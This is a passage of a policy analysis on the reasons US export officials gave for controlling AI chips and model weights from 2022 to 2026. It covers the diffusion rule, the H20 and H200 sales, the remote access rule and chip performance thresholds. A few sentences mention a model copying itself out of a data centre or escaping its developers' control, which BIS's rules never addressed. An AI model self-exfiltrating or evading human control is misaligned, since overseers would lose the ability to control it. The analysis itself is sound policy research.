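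The AI diffusion rule is the most important of these documents for the chip controls because BIS used it to regulate chips and AI models together. BIS explained that earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. With this rule, it wanted to control where anyone could gather enough chips to train the most advanced models, and where companies could store those models' weights. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

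| Destination | Advanced chips in large numbers | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if they certified how they would use the chips | No licence for companies based there, subject to security conditions when they stored the weights in other permitted countries |
| Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | Licences up to a national limit; higher limits for approved data centre operators | Presumption of denial for local companies |
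| Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. An approved operator could have about 40,000 H100s in each country at the start of 2025 and about 320,000 in 2027. Buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not need a licence.

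BIS chose the operators' limits to keep their clusters about twelve months, "or one generation", behind the size needed for the most advanced models. This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned for China in 2022, but BIS applied it to friendly countries. Military modernization would not have been a plausible reason to restrict Poland or Switzerland, so BIS had to explain why advanced AI should spread slowly even among such countries.

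### The harms BIS named

BIS's main explanation was that someone might steal the models or chips, or divert them to hostile users. It wrote that this risk existed even when the buyer was reliable and its government was a US ally. The hostile users might be states or "non-state actors", whom BIS had not cited in its reasons for the 2022 rule.

BIS listed almost the same four harms as for its memory control six weeks earlier: military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts with WMD, cyber operations, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It now attributed the list to the intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment, and for the first time explained how a model might help a non-expert. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could provide laboratory protocols and help troubleshoot, so that someone without training could produce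 a weapon cheaply. BIS also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on how AI could lower the barriers to WMD for states and others.

Two of these harms closely match the first two examples in Biden's definition. The third example, evasion of human control, is missing, and the list instead includes military uses and surveillance, the older reasons for the chip controls. BIS knew the order, because it quoted the order's definition of model weights in the same preamble. The omission may reflect the list's origin with intelligence agencies, which mostly study what adversaries might do.

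BIS went beyond deliberate misuse in one sentence. Introducing the point with "Importantly", it quoted the statement in Biden's National Security Memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. This could cover an accident or a model that acts against its operators' wishes, but BIS did not say which it meant and did not return to the subject. It mentioned AI agents, which can act on their own in the digital and physical world, only as tools that ordinary people might use to write code and attackers might use to break into networks.

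Near the end of its general argument, BIS listed the benefits of letting advanced AI spread in stages. These included "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" and time to develop "safety mitigations" before the strongest models and largest clusters spread around the world. This is closer to an AI safety reason than anything in the earlier chip rules. It covers risks from any developer's models, including risks that nobody has identified yet, and BIS saw delay as useful because it gives people time to learn.

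BIS did little to make the delay serve that purpose. The limits for approved operators rose every quarter until the start of 2027 on a published schedule, whether or not anyone had understood the latest models or made them safer. The rule did not require anyone to test a model before the next increase. BIS planned to review the limits with other departments each year, but only for the years after 2027. In the meantime, developers in the United States could train models of any size.

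BIS also cited American leadership in AI, but mostly as a reason for leniency. It argued that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store models near their foreign customers. It also barred American companies with the broadest approval from keeping more than half of their AI computing power outside the United States. BIS did not explain that limit in the preamble, but leadership seems a more likely motive than safety.

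Outside the preamble, BIS also connected the rule with the government's work on AI safety. Its web page about the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists Raimondo's speech at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes among the agency's public statements. Officials evidently thought the speech helped explain the rule, but a link on a web page is weak evidence of why they wrote the rule.

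### The control on closed weights

The rule was the first to put the weights of AI models on the Commerce Control List. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability, citing evidence that models trained with more computation generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

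BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Companies around the world already held the weights of smaller models, so controlling those weights would achieve nothing. Technical experts across the government also agreed that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS cited no test results to support this prediction.

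The argument for guarding the weights went roughly as follows:

1. Developers usually add safeguards so that a chatbot refuses, for example, to help with a nuclear or biological weapon.
2. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards more easily.
3. Weights are computer files that anyone can copy and send across the world in moments.
4. A single theft could therefore give a terrorist organisation permanent use of everything the model can do.

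The weights in this argument are mostly American, and the danger comes from a small group that steals them. This is an AI safety concern, because it would be just as serious if every AI company were American. The argument also relies on developers' safety practices, since stealing the weights would matter less if there were no safeguards to remove. But BIS did not require any safeguards. It controlled a model based on the computation used to train it, regardless of how carefully the developer had trained it. An American developer that kept its weights in the United States did not need a licence for them.

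BIS placed no new restrictions on using these models over the internet, which lets the developer keep the weights and refuse dangerous requests. It extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips covered by the EAR, because most companies that could train such a model depend on American technology.

The preamble is inconsistent about how BIS would treat applications. In one passage, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights. In another, it said it would presume approval for the close partners, as the table of destinations implies.

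### Why open weights were exempt

BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and noted that this was consistent with its general practice. It explained that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also said that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better algorithms that they kept secret. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

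Some of those benefits concerned safety. Small research groups can study an open model's safety and trustworthiness and develop defences against attacks that use AI, and governments and independent researchers can look for risks and ways to reduce them. BIS also cited commercial benefits, such as translation software from small companies. Safety research was therefore one of its reasons to leave some models uncontrolled, although elsewhere in the preamble BIS cited the need for safety measures as a reason for delay.

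Developers could also modify a published model without making it subject to export controls, as long as the extra training stayed below 25 percent of the original operations or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. BIS made another exception for closed models no more capable than the best open one. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would help judge this from widely used benchmark tests, so the institute's job under the rule was to compare models' capabilities rather than their dangers.

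BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. That is probably true, but it means the control would have become weaker as open models caught up with the best closed ones, even if the open models could help terrorists. BIS said the government would keep watching open models and might act if the risks grew.

### Security conditions for data centres

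Operators outside the close partner countries could obtain many more chips if BIS approved them first, and approval depended largely on security. The conditions included:

- compliance with demanding federal computer security standards, which an outside assessor would confirm every year
- no windows in the core server areas, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes
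- checks on staff, with a bar on people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country
- no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries
- storage of controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used
- limits on how fast data could leave any system that had access to the weights

The last condition was meant to prevent slow theft of a model's weights. Someone could extract one terabyte of weights in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slow enough to go unnoticed among ordinary traffic. The condition would have required any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months to run through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

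These are conditions for security, which protects a model from people. BIS did not ask operators to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for deceptive behaviour or prepare to shut a model down. Some of the measures would also serve safety, since a limit on outgoing data would obstruct a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, but BIS mentioned only human thieves, insiders and spies. Operators also had to respect human rights and not let their chips support censorship or unlawful surveillance, so BIS kept its third reason from 2022 as a condition of sale.

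### What follows for the chip rules

In its September 2024 reporting proposal, BIS wrote about accidents, asked about self-replication and included evasion of human control in the draft regulation. Kendler, who had presented the chip controls to the public, signed it. Less than three months later, BIS issued new chip rules that mentioned neither accidents nor loss of control. Given the proposal, it is unlikely that these later rules lacked safety reasons because BIS didn't have the vocabulary, because its officials thought the subject too speculative for a regulation, or because White House reviewers removed it.

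The absence of these reasons is therefore some evidence that these concerns played little part in the chip controls. The evidence is weaker for the October 2022 controls, which came a year before the order, when BIS had no official definition to use.

The obvious reply is that each law calls for its own kind of reason, and the three documents partly bear this out.

| | Cloud customer proposal | Reporting proposal | AI diffusion rule |
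|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Main legal basis | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Defense Production Act | ECRA |
| Whom it concerned | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | American developers and owners of large clusters | Foreign buyers of chips and holders of closed weights |
| Main reasons | Malicious foreign cyber activity | Supplies for national defence, accidents, cyberattacks on models, misuse | Theft and diversion, misuse by states and others, American leadership |
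| Loss of control | Not in Biden's instructions | In the definition and the list of tests, but not given as a reason | Absent |

Biden ordered both proposals in the same section and with the same training threshold, so comparing them helps show how the law behind each one affected the reasons BIS gave. BIS cited accidents where the law concerned the reliability of defence supplies, and foreign hackers where it concerned a cyber emergency. If the law can change the reasons this much for models of the same size, the absence of safety reasons from a rule about exports to China is weaker evidence of what officials believed.

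The same reply makes the safety reasons in the reporting proposal weaker evidence of concern about AI safety. The Defense Production Act required BIS to connect test results with defence, and accidents in military equipment were a convenient way to do so. BIS might have written the same paragraph without any particular worry about advanced AI. It also handled these proposals in different offices from the chip controls. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* noted that the cloud proposal came from a new office for information and communications technology, and the contact for the reporting proposal worked in an office that studies American industry. Kendler's signature shows that the chip officials knew about these concerns, but not that they shared them.

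The law does not fully explain the difference, though, because BIS issued the diffusion rule under the same statute as the chip rules, and that rule discussed theft by terrorists, safety mitigations and harm without malicious intent. ECRA evidently allowed such reasons, at least as part of a longer argument about national security. A better explanation is who the buyers were. Military reasons were enough to justify restricting China, so BIS had little need for others. But the diffusion rule restricted friendly countries, and for that BIS needed reasons that did not depend on the buyer being hostile, such as the dangers of the models themselves.

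This explanation does not account for why the diffusion rule omitted loss of control. BIS had a presidential definition that included it and had already quoted a warning about unintended harm, so it could easily have added a clause. Officials may not have taken the risk seriously. They may also have seen that the rule could do little about it, because a model that escapes its developers' control would probably do so first where they train it, and developers usually trained the most advanced models in the United States.

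## What reasons were given for loosening and tightening the controls in 2025 and 2026?

The second Trump administration said it was selling advanced chips to China for the sake of American leadership in AI, the same aim Sullivan had given for withholding them. The administration blocked one Nvidia chip in April 2025, allowed its sale again in July, made it possible to sell a much more powerful one in January 2026, and in November 2026 restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Officials defended the sales by arguing that the United States is safer if Chinese developers depend on American chips than if they have to turn to Chinese ones. In explaining these decisions, officials said almost nothing about dangers that AI would pose no matter who built it.

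Most of the explanations came from President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Jeffrey Kessler (Estevez's successor as head of BIS), and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

### The H20 letter of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip calculates slowly enough to stay under those limits, but its fast memory makes it good at running models that are already trained. On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The company told investors six days later and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

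According to Nvidia's filing, the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. A Commerce spokesman told reporters only that the department was carrying out the President's directive to safeguard "our national and economic security". Neither explanation mentions AI, although customers bought the H20 almost entirely for AI work.

As in August 2022, the reason in the letter follows a legal test. This time it was the test for supercomputers in China, which BIS had controlled since October 2022. The requirement again applied to every customer in China, whatever the customer planned to build.

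### Why the administration dropped the diffusion rule

BIS said in its press release of May 13, 2025, that the AI diffusion rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

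These objections concern the rule's downsides. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS had written the rule to keep advanced AI out of the hands of malicious actors. In the release, BIS did not argue that this danger was small or that the rule would have failed to reduce it. The rescission is evidence of the new officials' priorities, but it does not show what they thought about terrorists stealing a model.

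BIS published three pieces of guidance with the release. In the first, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, could violate American export controls because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. In another, it described how smugglers divert chips.

In the remaining document, which matters most for what came later, BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could require a licence, even on chips outside China, if the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This reason resembles the one BIS gave in October 2023, that a trained model can help an army. But a data centre in Malaysia would rarely know what a model was for. BIS had criticised its old rules on chip factories in 2022 for the same reliance on what suppliers knew.

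### Denial and export in the same plan

The White House published its general AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. But the plan was strict on chips. It called denying adversaries access to advanced computing power a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security" and recommended location checks on chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

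The plan also recommended selling as much American AI as possible to friendly countries, which might otherwise buy from China. Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, he called AI "foundational" and wanted American technology and standards adopted around the world. (The "stack" is the whole set of products, from chips to applications.) The two recommendations are compatible as long as the buyers are allies, and the plan did not recommend selling to China.

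Other parts of the plan concern the safety of American models. The White House wanted the government to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also wanted research into understanding and controlling AI systems, because nobody can fully predict how the best models behave, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. But it did not connect these points to the export controls. The Biden administration had kept the two subjects apart in much the same way in its 2024 memorandum.

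### Why officials let the H20 back in

Nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Officials gave at least three explanations for the reversal.

Lutnick told CNBC on July 15 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, and should sell the Chinese enough that their developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Sacks similarly argued that the sales would deny Huawei a protected home market, which it could otherwise use to grow and then compete abroad.

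Lutnick also said that the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used in talks with China. Bargaining is a different kind of reason, because a government can trade away a restriction even if it still believes the restriction made the country safer.

Money was another consideration. On August 11 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China. He said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete.

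None of the officials addressed the reason given in the April letter, that H20s could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That risk still existed in July, and the government's 15 percent share of the revenue did nothing to reduce it. Perhaps officials had never thought the risk very serious, or perhaps they did but judged the magnets more important. Bessent's remark supports the second explanation, though he made it after the deal, when it suited him to present the ban as a clever move.

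Members of both parties in Congress objected to the payments. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said the payments gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said they signaled to the world that American security principles were for sale. These objections are hard to answer on security grounds, because the payments do not change whether a chip is safe to sell.

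### The market-share argument

The market-share argument deserves a closer look, because it turns the earlier reasoning upside down. Sullivan held that the United States kept its lead by denying chips to China. Lutnick and Sacks held that it could keep its lead by selling them. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies will develop AI with or without American chips.
2. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and rewrite their software to run on Huawei's chips.
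3. These sales will give Huawei the money and experience to make better chips, which it will then sell to other countries.
4. If Nvidia sells China chips that are good but not its best, Chinese developers will keep using Nvidia's software, and Huawei will grow more slowly.
5. The United States will then earn the revenue, keep its best chips for itself, and retain something it can threaten to cut off.

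This argument is strongest on software. Developers write AI programs with tools that fit a particular make of chip, and switching takes months of work. Huawei would therefore struggle to sell chips in a country where most programmers know only Nvidia's tools. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, which he took as proof that the controls had failed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the controls did give Chinese companies a reason to look for other suppliers.

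The argument's weak point is its assumption that each American chip replaces a Chinese one. Kessler told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If Chinese companies wanted a million chips of about that quality, Nvidia could sell them 800,000 without taking any sales from Huawei, and those chips would add to China's computing power. Kessler warned the subcommittee not to take much comfort from his figure, since China was investing heavily to produce more. But the argument for selling now is weaker the further Huawei's production falls short of demand.

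The argument also depends on China accepting dependence on American chips. The Chinese government has wanted its own chip industry for years, and after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Sacks himself said that China was turning down American chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If he was right, Chinese companies would use American chips only for as long as they needed them, while the state kept building up Huawei. The United States would then have supplied China with the chips without making it dependent on them.

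Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had also objected in a July 2025 letter to Lutnick. They argued that the H20 was not outdated, because it could run models better than chips that BIS had banned, and that Chinese companies would use it to advance their most capable AI. In their view, the competition that mattered was between AI systems. A policy that protects Nvidia's position in chips but strengthens the Chinese companies that compete with OpenAI and Google may therefore help the US win only the less important market.

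The argument is much more persuasive outside China. A data centre operator in Brazil or the Gulf might really choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and Washington worries less about a friendly buyer gaining computing power. The argument therefore supports rescinding the diffusion rule better than it supports selling chips in China. In either place, it fits poorly with concern about AI safety. An official who feared what any very large model might do would see additional computing power as a risk, and would be little reassured that an American company had supplied it.

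### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had told President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25 percent of the sales. The H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, but Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, benefit taxpayers, protect national security and "keep America's lead in AI". He also said the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on weakened products that nobody wanted.

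Lutnick had justified sales of the H20 by the chip's low rank among Nvidia's products. That reason did not apply well to the H200, which many American companies were still using to train and run large models. The remaining justification was the narrower claim that China would be about a generation behind, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

Former officials again objected to the sales. Sullivan said that China's main problem was a shortage of computing power and that Trump was solving it for them. Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the sales would speed up China's military modernization in fields from nuclear weapons to cyberwarfare. Both men argued for denying China advanced chips for the same reasons officials had given in 2022 and 2023.

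BIS put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. In two sentences of the preamble, it said that the United States needed to maintain "technological superiority" and that the change was "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It did not explain how selling chips to China would achieve this. The preamble does not mention Huawei, market share or the habits of Chinese developers, which were part of Lutnick's and Sacks's reasoning. It also does not mention weapons of mass destruction, surveillance or frontier models, the reasons BIS had given for the presumption of denial it was now replacing. An agency does not have to refute its old reasons to change a policy, but the preamble leaves unclear whether BIS still believed them.

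BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This aim concerns the gap between the two countries, like the "relative AI advantage" in Kendler's 2023 briefing. Her other aim, to keep China from reaching certain dangerous capabilities at all, has no counterpart here. Two of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and making the chips for China must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

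Because the cap is set at half of American sales, selling more of these chips in the United States would raise the limit for China, whatever Chinese companies did with them. If Nvidia sold 400,000 to American users, it could send up to 200,000 to China, as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in all of 2025.

Other conditions are closer to the old concerns. The buyer has to screen those who use its chips remotely, and the exporter has to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Sales to military customers remain banned. BIS said the laboratory tests, which cover a sample of each batch, are meant to verify the chips' performance. The tests also bring chips made in Taiwan into the United States before they go to China, so the government could collect Trump's 25 percent as an import tariff. He imposed that tariff on such chips the day before the rule was published.

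None of the stated reasons easily explains why the rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the same chips outside China. A company in Shenzhen would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s than its subsidiary in Singapore. BIS may have wanted to know where the chips were, or it may simply have followed the deal Trump had announced, which was about China.

BIS also classified the loosening as a security measure. Another of Trump's orders requires agencies to offset the cost of new regulations, and BIS claimed an exemption because the "primary direct benefit" of this rule was to improve national security. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Commerce had approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips by November 2026,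 and Congress released information about them.

### The quarrel over Megaspeed

BIS also tightened the controls in September 2025 by extending the restrictions on listed companies to the companies they own. It then suspended this change for a year from November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), after a trade truce between Trump and Xi.

By autumn 2026 the administration was divided over how strict to be. The dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

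Caputo and Curi (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported on November 11 that Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick held it up (*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). Two days later, Bessent made part of the accusation in public, saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

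In remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, Trump offered a reason for the delay: "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China." He added that relations with China were very good and that he understood both sides. If he was right about the delay, Commerce held back for diplomatic reasons that it would not have put in a preamble. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and he may have been trying to excuse him.

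### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released the remote access rule on the day Trump spoke. In the summary, BIS wrote that the new restrictions would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

The rule closed a gap that BIS had left open. BIS decided in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the threshold of roughly 570 chips mentioned earlier, to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed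 country. Morrison Foerster noted that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among them.

The May 2025 guidance depended on whether the supplier knew that a model would serve the military. Under the new rule, the supplier needs to know where its customer is headquartered and how much computing power the customer uses. BIS made the same change for chip factories in 2022, when it replaced a test of purpose with a test of location and technical level.

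BIS said that computing power above the threshold can train and run advanced models. Some of these could support military and intelligence activities, which could threaten American security. The table sets BIS's examples of this threat beside the harms it had listed in the AI diffusion rule.

| Subject | AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WMD | Help for people without expertise | "More effective" weapons |
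| Conventional forces | Military and intelligence uses | Better advanced conventional weapons |
| Cyber operations | Powerful offensive operations | Coordinated espionage and targeted disruption |
| Theft of algorithms | Not listed | Listed |
| Disinformation | Not listed | Listed, as "weaponized" |
| Surveillance and human rights | Listed | Not listed |

The change in the first row is the most relevant to AI safety. BIS dropped the reference to non-experts, the part of the earlier list that came closest to an AI safety concern, and returned to its 2023 worry that a state could improve its existing weapons.

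"Algorithmic theft" is a new reason. BIS did not explain the phrase in that passage, but it probably means copying American developers' methods or models, a complaint that only makes sense about a rival. Kendler had already cited disinformation at the 2022 briefing. Surveillance, a stated reason since 2022, is missing from the list, but BIS introduced the list with "e.g.", so the omission may mean little.

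Loss of control appears in neither the summary nor this list. Every harm on the list requires a hostile government or company to use a model deliberately, and the reason for the rule would not apply if the customer were American. The rule is about dangerous AI capabilities in a rival's hands, in the terms used for the three invented sentences at the beginning.

### The exemption for recommender systems

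BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. It explained that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

The exemption shows that BIS did not aim to deny Chinese companies computing power for its own sake. It also departs from the military-civil fusion argument of 2022, because BIS trusted data centre operators to distinguish a recommender system from other software. That may be realistic, since an operator who rents out machines can observe more about how customers use them than a chip exporter can. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, so the exemption depends on someone detecting that use.

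There is also some tension with BIS's own list of harms. Social media companies use recommender systems to decide what hundreds of millions of people see, so these systems would be useful to anyone who wanted to spread disinformation. BIS was presumably thinking of models that write false stories and not of the software that distributes them.

The exemption is the clearest sign in the rule that BIS was concerned about what large general-purpose models can do. An official worried about AI safety might well have drawn the line in the same place, but so might one worried only about the Chinese army, since models that recommend products to shoppers have little military use.

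### How BIS and others described the rule

In its press release, BIS gave a simpler reason than in the rule: companies should not be able to get round existing restrictions by renting chips in a third country. It did not mention weapons, espionage or model training. It also said the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, which recalls the market-share argument.

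BIS closed the gap to prevent circumvention, a reason that holds only if the original restriction was worth having. The reasons for that restriction are in earlier documents. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but the law firm Morrison Foerster described some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals as "contestable". Wiley's account of the 2009 opinion suggests why those claims could be contested.

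BIS said it was requiring licences in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. These measures concern enforcement and don't add to the reasons for denying China the chips.

Others saw purposes in the rule beyond those BIS stated. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed it as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) linked the controls to growing concern about the dangers of AI in hacking and the design of biological weapons. Such concern was widespread in 2026, and BIS did name cyber operations and weapons of mass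 destruction. But in the rule BIS attributed those dangers to particular countries, and it was Johnson who linked the controls to a general fear of AI.

Congress was already pushing in the same direction. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News reported that Lawler saw the cloud as China's way to "sidestep" the controls. Senators had proposed that Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and that Commerce track where the chips go. The administration may have issued the rule partly to act before such laws passed, which would explain its timing more than its content.

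### Reading "Super Intelligence"

BIS's use of "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump issued on September 29, 2026 (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He signed it after meeting with technology executives, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* reported that the order covers agencies' websites, reports and policy documents but does not change existing laws.

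Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The deadline fell on November 28, nine days after the rule took effect. BIS therefore did not need a definition of superhuman AI to write about "advanced SI models", its new term for what it had earlier called advanced AI models. It did not use the new term everywhere. The AI diffusion rule keeps its name, and BIS's listed contact for technical questions directs a division for "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications".

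The wording can also mislead anyone who counts terms across the chip rules. A search for "artificial intelligence" will show a sudden decline at the end of 2026, but this does not reflect a change in what officials thought about the risks.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies often draft rules together, but the one that signs a rule rarely tells the public that others wrote it. Given the quarrel over Megaspeed, Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a measure that would annoy both Nvidia and Beijing. It may equally have been stating a fact that its rivals wanted known.

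Whatever the motive, the statement is hard to compare with earlier rules because different people may have written it. When BIS drops surveillance from its own list of harms and adds the theft of algorithms, that suggests the agency has changed its mind. If different people wrote the two lists, the change may reflect only what Treasury officials and the President's security staff usually think about. The Treasury enforces financial sanctions, and its officials had not written most of the government's case on chips.

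Bessent's department wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on chips in Malaysia, but it accepted their buying some of the same chips in China. On November 20, four days after the rule's release, Bessent said that the United States needed no further restrictions on the older Nvidia chips that it sold there, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The department's authorship of the rule therefore also does not mean that the stricter side had won the argument over sales to China.

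The two positions are compatible if the aim is to control how much computing power China gets. Under the January policy the government can count the chips, cap their number and collect its 25 percent, but none of this applied to rented data centres abroad. The positions are much harder to reconcile if the aim is to keep China from obtaining advanced models. BIS did not choose between these aims in the rule, and promised to review applications from the data centres case by case.

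## Do the technical details of the controls match the stated reasons?

The technical details of the controls fit the stated concern about frontier AI much better than they fit the other reasons. BIS built its tests around the chips that developers use to train large models, and its performance measure favours the fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Nuclear simulation, surveillance and most weapons depend less on chips above the thresholds, though there is a reasonable case for citing each of them as a reason for the controls.

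Thresholds are useful evidence of purpose because lowering one brings more products under licence, whereas an official can add surveillance to a list of reasons without restricting any more products. But thresholds don't reflect purpose alone. Exporters have to be able to check them, and BIS wrote in 2023 that it had worked "extensively" with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, to revise them.

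### The 2022 test and the A800

Training a large model requires chips that process data quickly and exchange it quickly with each other. In October 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips.

BIS later named the score total processing performance (TPP). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of the controls, quotes the official definition, which comes down to this formula:

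TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the 2 in the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip's score still varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

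Nvidia's A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. The table shows TPP and density for four chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds and the reported chip areas. The density column (TPP divided by chip area) matters only for the 2023 test.

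| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
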